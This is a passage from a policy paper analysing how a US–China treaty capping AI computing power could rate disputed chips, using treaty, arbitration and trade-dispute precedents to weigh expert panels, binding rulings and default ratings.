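If the two sides can't agree on experts, an appointing authority can appoint them. The head of the international bureau that coordinates the measurement institutes would be a reasonable choice for chip disputes. But the authority has to draw from the same small pool of experts, and it can come under political pressure, as the World Bank did when it paused the Indus appointments. The treaty should set a deadline for the appointment and name a substitute who takes over if the authority misses it.

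Under a common set of arbitration rules from the United Nations, the authority sends both sides the same list of at least three names. Each side crosses out those it objects to and ranks the rest, and the authority appoints the most acceptable person left. If each side may cross out any number of names, nobody may be left. A limit on strikes prevents this:

names left ≥ names on the list − 2 × strikes per side

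If each government can strike three of seven names, at least one person always remains. The method keeps out anyone whom either government seriously distrusts. But it also tends to remove engineers with strong published opinions, who may be the most knowledgeable, and the person who remains may not be someone either side would have chosen.

A panel with one expert from each side and a neutral chair is easier for governments to accept, because each has its own expert who can explain the result at home. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty responds to the same distrust by supporting each country's own verification efforts. If Puig and Strezhnev are right, however, the two national experts will lean towards the governments that chose them. If the panel then takes the middle of the three figures, the chair in effect decides alone. If it takes the average, each national expert can shift the result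 by exaggerating, as the governments could if their own claims were averaged. The national experts are therefore more useful for finding mistakes than for voting.

Disclosure rules would require candidates to list their employers, shares and research grants. The International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest cover many such ties from the previous three years. A chip engineer who has been out of the industry that long can miss a whole generation of hardware, so a strict ban on recent employees would exclude the people with current knowledge. A ban on working for a chipmaker after serving on the panel might do more good, since an expert who hopes for a job at Nvidia or Huawei has a reason to favor that company. The treaty body would have to pay experts well to make up for the lost job opportunities.

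Disclosure alone can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and they inflated their advice more when the other person knew about this incentive than when it was kept secret.

Repeating the test in several laboratories deals with a different risk, which is that one team makes a mistake or bends to pressure. There could be one laboratory in the United States, one in China and two elsewhere, all reporting at the same moment. Measurement institutes treat two results as consistent if the gap between them is no larger than their combined margin of error:

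gap ≤ √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

If one laboratory reports 0.72 ± 0.01 and another 0.75 ± 0.02, the gap of 0.03 exceeds the combined margin of about 0.022. Somebody has to find out why the results differ before the treaty body issues a rating.

Repetition doesn't help with an error that all the laboratories share. If c is the shared error, s the typical error of a single laboratory and n the number of laboratories, the typical error of their average is:

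error of the average = √(c² + s² ÷ n)

Suppose every laboratory uses the same slow compiler, which lowers the rating by 0.05, and each adds a random error of 0.02. A single laboratory would then be wrong by about 0.054, and the average of four by about 0.051. The extra laboratories would barely reduce the error, but they would make everyone more confident in the inaccurate rating. At least two of the laboratories should therefore write their own software.

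### Protecting trade secrets

Raters can't settle some disputes by timing a chip from the outside. To find out whether anyone could revive a disabled core, they may have to read the design files or the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. In patent cases, American courts routinely have the owner put its source code on an offline computer in a locked room. Experts approved for the case read it there, and they may take notes and print a limited number of pages. For a chip dispute, the room could be in Geneva, and the raters would leave with an answer such as "25 active cores, none recoverable".

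The owner could show the raters a false design file. To make this harder, the treaty could require the owner to deposit a digital fingerprint of the file when it registers the chip. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the design but changes completely if anyone alters the file. It would expose a file swapped in later, but not one that was false from the start. To detect that, the raters would have to compare the design with photographs of a real chip.

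Huawei has already accepted an arrangement of this kind. In 2010 it opened a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearance examined the code in its telecoms equipment. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but from 2014 a board led by a senior British intelligence official supervised its work. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks, and it criticised the quality of Huawei's software engineering. Company funding evidently doesn't rule out findings the company dislikes if someone else supervises the staff.

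For years the centre also struggled to confirm that the equipment ran the code its staff had read. Chip raters would face the same problem, and to solve it they would have to build the firmware themselves from the files in the room and load it onto the sample chips.

Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. New American export rules had cut the company off from many of its chip suppliers, and British officials said they could no longer be confident about the security of the replacement chips. This change in American law overturned the policy that the laboratory served, even though the laboratory had kept Huawei's secrets for ten years.

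## Whether the United States and China would accept a binding decision

Either government could refuse to apply a chip rating even if the laboratory's work were flawless. Neither the United States nor China has ever let outsiders decide how much of its military hardware counts towards a limit. Any forecast of whether they would accept binding chip ratings therefore has to be based on theories of why states give up the final say and on how the two countries have treated rulings on other subjects.

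### The cost of a binding clause

Most treaties leave the final say with the governments that signed them. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman (2002) checked 100 treaties published by the United Nations and found only 20 in which the parties had promised in advance to let a third party settle their disputes. Twelve of those 20 were bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign companies.

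Guzman, a law professor, found this puzzling, because a binding clause makes a promise more credible. A state has more to lose from breaking a treaty if a tribunal can publicly name it as the violator. He rejected the common explanation that governments want to keep control of their disputes, because a binding clause still lets them negotiate first, just as most people who sue each other settle out of court. He also rejected the common explanation that they fear losing, because a government with many treaties should win some cases and lose others, and it can always ignore a ruling it finds intolerable.

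His own explanation turns on what happens to the loser's loss. In an ordinary contract case the loser pays damages and the winner receives them. A state that loses before an international tribunal mostly loses reputation, which does the winner no good. A binding clause therefore makes breaches rarer, but each breach that still happens costs the two states more in total. Adding up Guzman's condition for both states, and leaving out the small credit they earn for signing such a clause, gives this test for whether the clause is worth having:

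q × G > (1 − p − q) × R

Here p is the chance that both states comply without the clause, and q is how much the clause raises that chance. G is the states' combined gain when both comply instead of one cheating, and R is the cheating state's loss of reputation. Suppose p is 80%, G is 20 and R is 10. If the clause raises compliance by five percentage points, the states can expect to gain 1.0 from compliance and lose 1.5 in reputation, so they should leave it out. If it raises compliance by ten points, they can expect to gain 2.0 and lose 1.0, so they should include it.

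On this theory, a compute cap between two rivals is a poor candidate for a binding clause. A bad reputation would hardly stop a government that thought its security depended on having more chips, so q would be small. Guzman also expects binding clauses to be rarer in treaties with only two parties, because most of the benefit of learning who cheats then goes to countries outside the treaty.

Ratings may be an easier case than treaty violations, though this is an inference from Guzman's model and he does not discuss them. A laboratory that rates a new chip at 0.77 H100-equivalents accuses nobody of cheating, so R should be low. Guzman expects states to accept binding decisions more readily when the loser's loss is the winner's gain, as with damages. Ratings work in a similar way, because a higher rating for Huawei's 910C reduces the number China may own, which benefits the United States. He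 also expects states to accept decisions more readily when the tribunal makes few mistakes, and a timing test should produce few. Most of this advantage would disappear if the laboratory also had to decide whether China had broken the treaty.

### A random sample of treaties

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied the same question in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (2007), using a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. She found that about half had any provision for disputes. That is far more than Guzman's one in five, probably because she counted every kind of procedure, including friendly negotiation, while he counted only provisions for binding decisions by outsiders.

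Koremenos's sample later grew to 234 agreements. She explains in *The Continent of International Law* (2009) that one group of coders classified the problem each agreement was meant to solve, while a separate group answered more than 500 questions about its design. This kept the coders from inferring the problem from the design.

Koremenos found that a dispute provision was more likely when an agreement involved uncertainty, an incentive for each side to cheat while the other complies, or time inconsistency, which means that a government may later regret a promise that suited it when it signed. A compute cap would involve all three, because nobody knows what the next chips will look like, each side would gain from a secret surplus, and a country that took the lead in chipmaking might come to resent the limit. These results suggest that the two governments would write some dispute procedure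 into the treaty, but not that it would be binding, since a joint commission would also count as a provision.

According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, 63% of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal part in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Almost half of economic agreements provide for formal punishment, but far fewer security agreements do. States that limit their weapons are thus fairly willing to let outsiders monitor them, but less willing to let outsiders punish them. Rating a chip is closer to monitoring than to punishment, at least until a rating puts a country over the cap.

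Both studies describe what governments write into treaties, not whether a great power obeys a ruling it dislikes. Probably few of the treaties in either sample were between two states as able to ignore a ruling as the United States and China are.

### Rulings against the United States

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and supporting the Contra rebels. The United States had accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1946, but three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States tried to exclude disputes about Central America. The court ruled in November that it could hear the case anyway. The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985, and that October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the court's general jurisdiction. The court ruled for Nicaragua on most points in June 1986. The United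 States vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for compliance and kept funding the rebels. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which was friendly to the United States, dropped the claim for compensation.

The same court had decided another American case six weeks before its November ruling. The United States and Canada had asked it to draw their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine. The United States had claimed all of the Georges Bank fishing grounds, but it accepted the court's decision to give Canada a rich part of them. The two governments had chosen to bring this one question to court, had a strong say in which judges would hear it, and had asked for a technical expert to help with the line. We can't tell from the comparison which of these features mattered most, because losing a dispute with an ally over fish is much easier to accept than losing one over a covert war.

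The United States has also accepted binding arbitration with an enemy. In 1981, as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran, it set up a claims tribunal with Iran. Each country appoints three of the nine members, and the other three come from third countries. The tribunal kept working after two Iranian members assaulted a Swedish colleague in 1984, and in 1991 Washington paid Iran $278 million to settle claims over weapons it had never delivered. Nearly all the claims were about money, which fits Guzman's argument about transfers, and the tribunal has had no say in how many weapons either country may own.

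The United States has sometimes complied with trade rulings too. In December 2003 President George W. Bush lifted steel tariffs after losing a WTO case in which China was one of the complainants. The European Union had threatened to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports. More recently the United States has disabled the WTO's appeal court, as its appeal in the tax credits case shows.

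### Rulings against China

China's present government has never accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. But in 1996 it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for compulsory arbitration, and in 2006 it used its right to exclude disputes over sea boundaries and military activities. In January 2013 the Philippines brought a case about Chinese claims in the South China Sea, framed to avoid the excluded subjects. China said the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries and refused to take part. In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of that sea had no legal basis. China called the award null and void and has never complied with it.

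China did not appoint anyone to the tribunal in the South China Sea case, so the president of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg chose four of the five arbitrators. He was Japanese, and Chinese officials cited his nationality and past work for the Japanese government as evidence of bias. An appointing authority for chip disputes could likewise keep a case moving when one side refuses to take part, but that side could accuse the authority of bias.

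Some of the arbitrators' findings were also close to technical measurements. They had to decide whether particular reefs stood above water at high tide, because a reef that doesn't has no territorial sea of its own. They studied old nautical surveys and consulted a hydrographer. China rejected these findings along with the rest of the ruling, so calling a question technical won't stop a government from rejecting the answer when it is part of a ruling on something that government considers vital.

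China's record on trade is better. In 2014, the United States, the European Union and Japan won a WTO case against its restrictions on rare earth exports. China ended its export quotas at the start of 2015 and its export duties that May. In 2025 it restricted these exports again by requiring licences, this time citing national security.

In its April 2025 white paper on trade with the United States, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), China says it is committed to settling disputes through dialogue and consultation. A month later, China and 32 other countries signed the convention that created the International Organization for Mediation, based in Hong Kong. The United States has not joined. A mediator helps two governments look for a settlement but can't impose one, so either can reject the result. China's leading role in founding the organization suggests that it will accept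 outside help on terms that leave it a veto.

### The dispute chapter of the 2020 trade agreement

The "Phase One" trade agreement that the United States and China signed on 15 January 2020 is the best evidence of what the two governments will accept from each other. Chapter 7 of the *Economic and Trade Agreement*, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, sets up a dispute office in each government. A government with a complaint sends it to the other government's office, so the accused side makes the first assessment. Complaints are confidential unless both sides agree to share them.

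| Step | Who handles it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The accused government's office | 10 working days |
| First talks | One designated official from each side | Day 21 after the complaint arrives |
| Second talks | Deputy US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice minister | Day 45 |
| Top-level meeting | US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier | 30 days after the complaining side asks for it |
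| Talks on a response | Both governments | None |
| Action | The complaining government alone, if the talks fail | None |

A complaint can reach the top officials in about 75 days, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) puts the whole process at 90 days. In urgent cases, either top official can skip the lower levels. If the other side can't or won't schedule the top-level meeting in time, the complaining government may act without it. The accused side would therefore gain nothing by refusing to meet, although refusal protected Russia's position under New START.

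The complaining government may suspend one of its own obligations or take another "proportionate" measure. It decides for itself whether the other side is at fault and what counts as proportionate. The accused government may not retaliate against or challenge a measure it believes was taken in good faith. If it believes the measure was taken in bad faith, its only remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement. Either side can also end the agreement on 60 days' notice without giving a reason.

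*The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020), posted on a trade law blog the day the deal was signed, pointed out that no neutral body decides disputes under the chapter. It questioned what the chapter added, since the United States was already imposing tariffs whenever it objected to Chinese trade practices, and doubted that China would respond any differently without a neutral ruling.

If the chapter were applied to chips, the United States might complain to Beijing that the 910C should be rated 0.77 instead of 0.61. After about three months of talks, it could declare China over the cap and exceed it by the same amount itself. China would then have to accept the American figure in practice or leave the treaty. The procedure is quick and cannot deadlock, but it turns a dispute over one chip into a decision about whether to keep the whole agreement. It also favours whichever government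 would mind the treaty's collapse less.

### The missed purchases

Under the same agreement, China made an unusually measurable promise to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than a baseline set by its 2017 purchases. The Congressional Research Service reports that China met about 57% of its total commitment, partly because of the pandemic and partly because it was looking for other suppliers of food and energy. China also rushed to get its shipping containers back from American ports before exporters there could refill them, which may have reduced its purchases too.

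Complaints are confidential, so outsiders can't be sure whether the United States ever filed one about the purchases. It took no public action under the dispute chapter, although it kept most of its earlier tariffs. On 24 October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended, it opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) judge whether another country has broken a trade agreement and respond with tariffs. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) puts the shortfall at more than $217 billion out of more than $535 billion promised. By that count, China met about 59% of its commitment, slightly more than the other American estimate.

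US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said on 30 October that the US trade investigation of China would continue despite a new truce (TTNews, *US Pushes Ahead With China Trade Probe Despite Truce*). China's commerce ministry denied the charge in February 2026 and told Washington not to "shift blame" (Wang, 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*). In May it was still undecided what to do if China was found at fault.

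The blog's doubts about the chapter look justified, but it is harder to say that a neutral panel would have done better. Both governments publish trade statistics, so the size of the shortfall was always fairly clear. A panel might have ruled on whether the pandemic excused it, but someone would still have had to make China buy more. A compute treaty would face the same enforcement problem after any rating dispute, even with good measurements.

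Neither government seems to have concluded that it needs an outsider to settle disputes. Seth (2026), in *US tariff probe unlikely to derail fall Xi-Trump meeting*, reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up joint boards of trade and investment. In November, in a separate investigation, USTR (2026) decided on its own authority that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce. The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that China is one of the 14 and faces extra duties of 15 to 20%.

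### Consensus or a delegated measurement

This record makes a good case that only consensus is realistic. Both powers rejected rulings on matters they considered vital, and they excluded outsiders from the dispute procedure they wrote for themselves. Koremenos (2014) argues that an agreement without incentives to comply need not be meaningless, since pressure can come from outside the text. On the consensus view, a treaty that demanded binding arbitration would fail in the US Senate or in Beijing, and a weaker treaty would be better than none.

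But the rulings the two powers rejected held that they had broken the law or had no right to something they claimed. Nobody has asked them to accept a laboratory's measurement of a chip's speed under a formula they wrote themselves. The Gulf of Maine case suggests that the United States can accept a third party's answer to a question it has defined in advance. The disarmament figures in Koremenos's sample suggest the same.

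China made a related concession in 2022. A US law would have banned Chinese companies from US stock exchanges unless the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US regulator, could inspect their auditors. China had resisted such inspections for more than a decade, partly on grounds of state secrecy. Under an agreement signed that August, the board chose which audits to examine, and more than 30 of its staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. The board alone was to judge whether it had received full access, and in December it concluded that it had. Because the board was not neutral, the case is better evidence of US leverage than of Chinese trust. Still, Beijing let foreigners examine sensitive files and reach their own conclusion when the question was narrow and refusing could have shut Chinese companies out of US exchanges.

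This kind of delegation has a serious weakness once a state has filled its cap, because a higher rating then puts the state over the limit. The treaty could reduce this problem by giving the state a fixed period, perhaps six months, to retire chips before anyone could call the surplus a violation. After that, the governments would still judge compliance themselves. With such a period, it seems possible to negotiate binding measurement, though no precedent comes close enough to make it likely. Agreement on general arbitration over everything in the treaty seems much less plausible.

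### When a neutral figure is attractive

A government compares a neutral rating with the rating it would otherwise have to accept. It would usually rather rate its own chips itself, but it has good reason to fear letting the other side do the same. Since each government both owns chips and challenges the other side's ratings, its view of neutral rating depends on which concern is stronger.

Suppose both countries fill a cap of one million H100-equivalents and rate their own chips. If each understates its ratings by 10%, each actually holds about 1.11 million. A neutral rater would bring both back to one million without changing the balance between them, and both might welcome that. But suppose China can understate by 20% and the United States by only 5%. China then holds 1.25 million and the United States about 1.05 million, so a neutral rater would help the United States by removing China's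 advantage.

The second case may be more accurate for chips already on sale. Nvidia publishes specifications, and thousands of outside programmers have timed its products, so Washington could hardly claim that an H100 was slow. Huawei has never published chip-level figures for the Ascend 910B. On this evidence, the United States has more to gain from neutral testing, and China would want something in return for agreeing to it.

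China has a reason to accept a binding decision because it can't buy some of the American chips that would be rated. American export controls keep Nvidia's newest accelerators out of the country, and Google builds chips mainly for its own data centres. Chinese engineers may have little information about how fast these chips run beyond the manufacturers' claims. A neutral laboratory with the right to take samples would give Beijing a speed measurement that it could not easily get by itself, and this would matter more with each new American chip.

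The performance gap between American and Chinese chips also affects which rating method each side would accept. Nvidia lists its B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2.3 H100-equivalents, so China needs about three 910Cs to match one. If Chinese chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed in real use than American chips do, China will prefer measured ratings and the United States will prefer nominal ones. Both could trust the same laboratory and still disagree about what it should test, so they would have to agree on the formula first.

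If the gap persists, it may make a binding clause harder to agree on. In Guzman's model, such clauses are less likely when one side expects to be at fault more often than the other, unless the other side compensates it. A government that expected most corrections to go against its own chips would want a higher cap, or some other concession, before it let anyone else measure them.

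## Which rating applies while a dispute is pending

Even if both governments agreed to accept a laboratory's figure, the disputed chips would keep running while the laboratory produced it. The treaty therefore needs a default rule for which rating applies until the dispute ends. If the drafters leave this rule out, the owner's declared rating will apply in practice, as the American count did for eight years under New START. Nobody has tried such a rule on chips, so the arguments for any version rely on arithmetic and on agreements about other subjects.

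### The arithmetic of a pending dispute

Suppose again that China fills a cap of one million H100-equivalents with Ascend 910Cs, which it rates at 0.61 and the United States rates at 0.77. The computing power China really has during the dispute is:

real total = cap × (correct rating ÷ default rating)

If China's rating of 0.61 applies during the dispute and 0.77 proves right, China has about 263,000 H100-equivalents too many. If 0.77 applies and 0.61 proves right, it has about 208,000 too few. The error is therefore larger in the owner's favour than against it. Both figures use the unrounded speeds from Rahman and from Xue and colleagues.

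The error grows with each month. The table expresses it in months of work by a full legal stockpile.

| Length of the dispute | Surplus if 0.61 applies and 0.77 is right | Shortfall if 0.77 applies and 0.61 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (a prompt laboratory test) | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 21 months (the expert at Baglihar) | 5.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 8 years (the New START conversion dispute) | 25 months | 20 months |

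These figures are upper limits, because a state that had not yet filled its cap would need time to buy the extra chips and might hesitate to buy chips it could soon have to switch off. Still, judging by the table, a poor default does little damage if the dispute is short, since a three-month error amounts to about three weeks of computing either way.

### The disagreement point

The default also affects what the two governments agree on if they settle the dispute themselves. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) analysed how two parties divide a gain when either can refuse. The division depends on what each would get if the talks failed, called the disagreement point, because neither will accept less than that.

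When no outside body is expected to decide a rating dispute, the disagreement point is the default rating, d, which applies if the two sides never agree. The owner prefers d to any higher rating, and the challenger prefers d to any lower one. If they cared only about the rating, d would be the only one both would sign, even if their engineers thought it was wrong.

Disputes do have other costs, such as officials' time, bad publicity and uncertainty for companies buying chips. Suppose the owner would accept an increase of up to k₁ in the rating to be rid of the dispute, and the challenger a decrease of up to k₂. They can then agree on any rating between d − k₂ and d + k₁. If they choose the middle of that range:

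settlement = d + (k₁ − k₂) ÷ 2

With a default of 0.61, k₁ = 0.03 and k₂ = 0.01, the parties would settle at 0.62. The formula does not include the chip's correct rating.

It comes back in once the two sides expect a neutral decision. Suppose the 910C has a useful life of 48 months, and both governments expect an expert to measure m after T months. If they don't settle, the average rating over the chip's life will be:

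fallback = (T × d + (48 − T) × m) ÷ 48

If d is 0.61 and m is 0.77, the fallback is 0.76 for a decision after three months, 0.70 for one after 21 months, and 0.61 if there is never a decision. A chip is worth most when it is new, so the true fallback is probably somewhat closer to the default. Even so, a short deadline achieves much of what a fair default would, and it may be easier to negotiate because it doesn't favour either side in advance.

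### Seven possible defaults

The treaty could use the owner's figure, the challenger's, the higher of the two, their midpoint, or a formula based on the chip's specifications. It could also forbid anyone to install the chip until it has a rating, or set a provisional rating that expires. These options would have the following results for the 910C.

| Default | Provisional rating | Error if 0.77 is right (H100-equivalents) | Error if 0.61 is right (H100-equivalents) | Who gains from delay |
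|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's figure | 0.61 | 263,000 too many | None | Owner |
| Challenger's figure, or the higher one | 0.77 | None | 208,000 short | Challenger |
| Midpoint | 0.69 | 116,000 too many | 116,000 short | Whoever exaggerated more |
| Specification formula | About 0.77 | None | 208,000 short | Depends on the formula |
| Ban on installing | None | Every new chip idle | Every new chip idle | Challenger |
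| Expiring rating | 0.61, then 0.77 | 263,000 too many at first | 208,000 short later | Owner, then challenger |

Applying the owner's declared rating during a dispute causes the least disruption. Data centres keep running, and the challenger gains nothing by inventing a dispute, because the rating changes only if the challenge succeeds. But the owner has an incentive to declare a low rating and then answer questions slowly. A deadline would help only if a different rating applied once the owner missed it. The treaty could also require the owner to offset any excess compute by using less later, which would remove part of the gain.

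Using the challenger's figure has the opposite fault. If the United States could name any number, it might claim twice the rating it believed was correct, which would hold China to half its cap until someone ruled on the claim. It could do the same to each new Chinese chip. The drafters would have to limit how many challenges a government may have open at once, and how far its figure may exceed the owner's without a supporting test. They could also penalize a government that repeatedly loses, preferably by lowering its compute cap, since laboratory fees are too small to deter it.

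A challenger under a cap almost always claims a higher figure than the owner, so taking the higher figure has the same result in practice as taking the challenger's, though it sounds more neutral. The rule improves if each claim must rest on a measurement or a published specification. The challenger could then no longer invent a number, though it could still pick the highest published estimate, which for the 910C is TrendForce's 0.81. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already uses a "whichever is higher" rule to count the operations in a training run, taking either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the format used.

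The midpoint halves the error, or nearly halves it, but each side can move it by exaggerating, just as it could if an expert chose the midpoint. Sealed claims, exchanged at the same time and published afterwards with the evidence, would discourage the worst exaggeration. They would not stop two governments from exaggerating if each expected the other to do so.

A formula uses neither side's claimed rating, so neither side gains by inflating its own. For the 910C, the formula would give 0.77 using the Shenzhen laboratory's figures. The owner may then be tempted to misstate or withhold the specifications, which are often missing anyway. When Li and colleagues rated an accelerator from the Chinese firm Muxi, the firm had not published the speed of the links between chips, so they used the figure for a newer model. For chips from Hygon, another Chinese firm, they found sources giving 24.5 trillion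 16-bit operations per second for the K100 and 192 trillion for the similarly named K100-AI, so taking the wrong entry from a product list would produce an almost eightfold error.

The choice of formula can also favour one side. The Ascend 910B rates much lower on specifications alone than with the benchmarks that Li and colleagues include. If the United States argued for benchmarks, a default based on specifications would therefore favour China during the dispute. The drafters should fix the formula before either government knows which chips it will help. Where data are missing, they should use an assumption unfavourable enough that the chip's owner would want to correct it.

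A ban on installing the disputed chip prevents any surplus from new hardware, but it gives the challenger the most to gain from stalling. At the $26,000 each that Rahman assumes, 100,000 new chips sitting in a warehouse would lose about $54 million in value a month over a four-year life. China could use such a rule against each new Nvidia product, and American companies release at least as many new chips as Chinese companies do, so Washington would probably resist it. Under a similar rule in the MIRI draft, a training run above 10²² operations cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing. A ban on chips would need a time limit, after which the owner could install them at a high provisional rating.

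A provisional rating that expires, like the Director-General's thirty-day changes in the same draft, puts pressure on whichever side dislikes what comes next. If the old rating returns after thirty days, the side that prefers it can simply wait. A better rule would apply the owner's figure for perhaps sixty days and the higher one after that, because the owner has the chips, software and design files, and can do most to finish the test quickly. The rating could also rise gradually. An increase of 0.01 a week would take it from 0.61 to 0.77 in sixteen weeks, avoiding a large change on a single day. The challenger might stall so that the higher rating takes effect, so the clock should stop whenever the challenger misses one of its own deadlines.

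### The automatic return of sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear work, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union lifted sanctions. The deal's text, attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), set out a complaints process with a time limit for each step.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Joint Commission of all the participants | 15 days |
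| Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both at once | 15 days |
| Joint Commission again, to consider the board's opinion | 5 days |
| Security Council vote on whether sanctions stay lifted | 30 days |

The advisory board would have three members, one appointed by each side and one independent, and its opinion would not be binding. If the complaining state was still dissatisfied after these steps and considered the breach significant, it could notify the Security Council, which would vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no resolution passed within 30 days, the old sanctions would return automatically. This reversed the usual effect of a veto, because a permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and members friendly to Iran could not block their return.

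The process is supposed to take 65 days. Britain, France and Germany started it on 14 January 2020, after Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in response to the American withdrawal of 2018. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the first stage was extended on 23 January, and from 4 February it had no end date. The participants could extend the time limits by consensus, so the process could continue indefinitely once none of them wanted to reach the last step. The United States tried to restore the sanctions alone that August, but most of the Security Council held that it had given up that right by leaving the deal.

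The three European governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) reports that South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the required resolution, and that it received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay failed by the same numbers a week later, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions 'Snapback' Deadline* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the sanctions returned on schedule on 28 September, despite opposition from two permanent members.

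The default worked as a procedure. A compute treaty could copy it by letting the higher rating apply after a fixed period unless both governments vote otherwise. But the losing side soon attacked the procedure. Russia argued that the Europeans had never completed the earlier steps, and a paper circulated at the United Nations (2025) accused them of undermining the deal themselves. In September 2026, Russia told the Council that the resolution had expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

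Russia and China could not prevent the return of the sanctions, but they could make them harder to enforce. The Council was supposed to have a panel of experts to monitor compliance. The Secretary-General proposed its members, but they never won approval. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026. A default rating would have the same weakness if applying it required further votes. The treaty should tie the default rating to a register that the staff update automatically.

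The Europeans probably waited more than five years to use this default partly because it was so severe. Iran had declared in advance that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so using the default threatened the whole deal. Meanwhile, Iran's enriched uranium grew to more than 8,400 kilograms, over forty times the agreed limit by the Europeans' count. A default for chips should affect only the disputed chip, so that a government can use it with less risk to the rest of the treaty.

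The deal also had a softer deadline, which would suit a ban on installing new chips. Iran agreed to rebuild its reactor at Arak to a design that the Joint Commission had to approve. The commission would aim to finish its review within three months, and if it took longer, Iran could start the dispute process against the other parties. An owner waiting for a chip rating could have the same right.

### Conservative estimates under the Kyoto Protocol

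The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gases that industrial countries could emit from 2008 to 2012. Each country calculated its own emissions, so it had an incentive to report a low number, as an owner does under a compute cap. Teams of outside experts reviewed the figures. If a country failed to fix data that were missing or did not follow the agreed methods, the experts could substitute their own estimate, called an adjustment.

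Rules published by UNFCCC (2005), the UN's climate body, made these estimates deliberately unfavourable to the country:

adjusted estimate = experts' estimate × conservativeness factor

The factor depended on how uncertain that kind of figure usually was. The rules set it at roughly the 75th percentile of the likely values, so that the true emissions would be higher than the adjusted estimate only about one time in four. An adjustment could never reduce a country's emissions below its own report. Applied to a hypothetical first estimate of 0.72 for a chip, the factors would give these ratings:

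| Uncertainty of the estimate | Kyoto factor | Provisional rating |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| 10% to 30% | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| 30% to 50% | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 100% | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.99 |

This seems a better default than either government's claim. A neutral engineer makes the estimate, so neither government gains much by exaggerating. The owner can lower its own rating by handing over samples and specifications that reduce the uncertainty, and it keeps the higher rating for as long as it stalls. The challenger might gain by keeping the uncertainty high, but it usually has little evidence to withhold.

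Under the Kyoto Protocol, resolving a dispute over a country's emissions inventory could take 55 weeks from the inventory's due date. The experts had up to 25 weeks to list the problems. The country then had six weeks to respond, the experts eight weeks to calculate and draft, and the country four more weeks to accept or object. If it objected, the enforcement branch of a compliance committee had twelve weeks to decide. This delay was acceptable because emissions were added up over five years and accounts were settled at the end.

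Slovakia took such a disagreement to the enforcement branch in 2012. Experts had visited the country in August 2011 and proposed fourteen adjustments to its figures for 2008 and 2009, according to UNFCCC's *Decision on a Disagreement Whether to Apply Adjustments to Inventories* (2012). They proposed nine for road transport because Slovakia had not explained the values in its computer model. The other five were for gases used in products such as fire extinguishers and aerosols. Slovakia had reported no emissions of these gases, but the experts thought some were very likely because its neighbours had them. Together the adjustments would have raised Slovakia's total by 0.8%.

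The climate secretariat received the experts' report on 8 May 2012. The branch's members learned of the disagreement on 17 May and decided it on 14 July, within the twelve-week limit. At a hearing a few days before the decision, Slovakia finally explained its road model, and the nine transport adjustments were dropped. Slovakia accepted the other five. The branch's expert advisers said that Slovakia could have avoided the adjustments by answering the reviewers' questions properly.

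The outcome suggests that an unfavourable estimate can get a reluctant government to provide information. But a 0.8% change mattered very little to Slovakia, and a state 26% over a compute cap would fight much harder. The branch also found Slovakia's reporting system inadequate, in a wider case that it closed in July 2013 after Slovakia enlarged its team and trained its staff (UNFCCC's *Decision on Resolution of the Questions of Implementation* (2013)).

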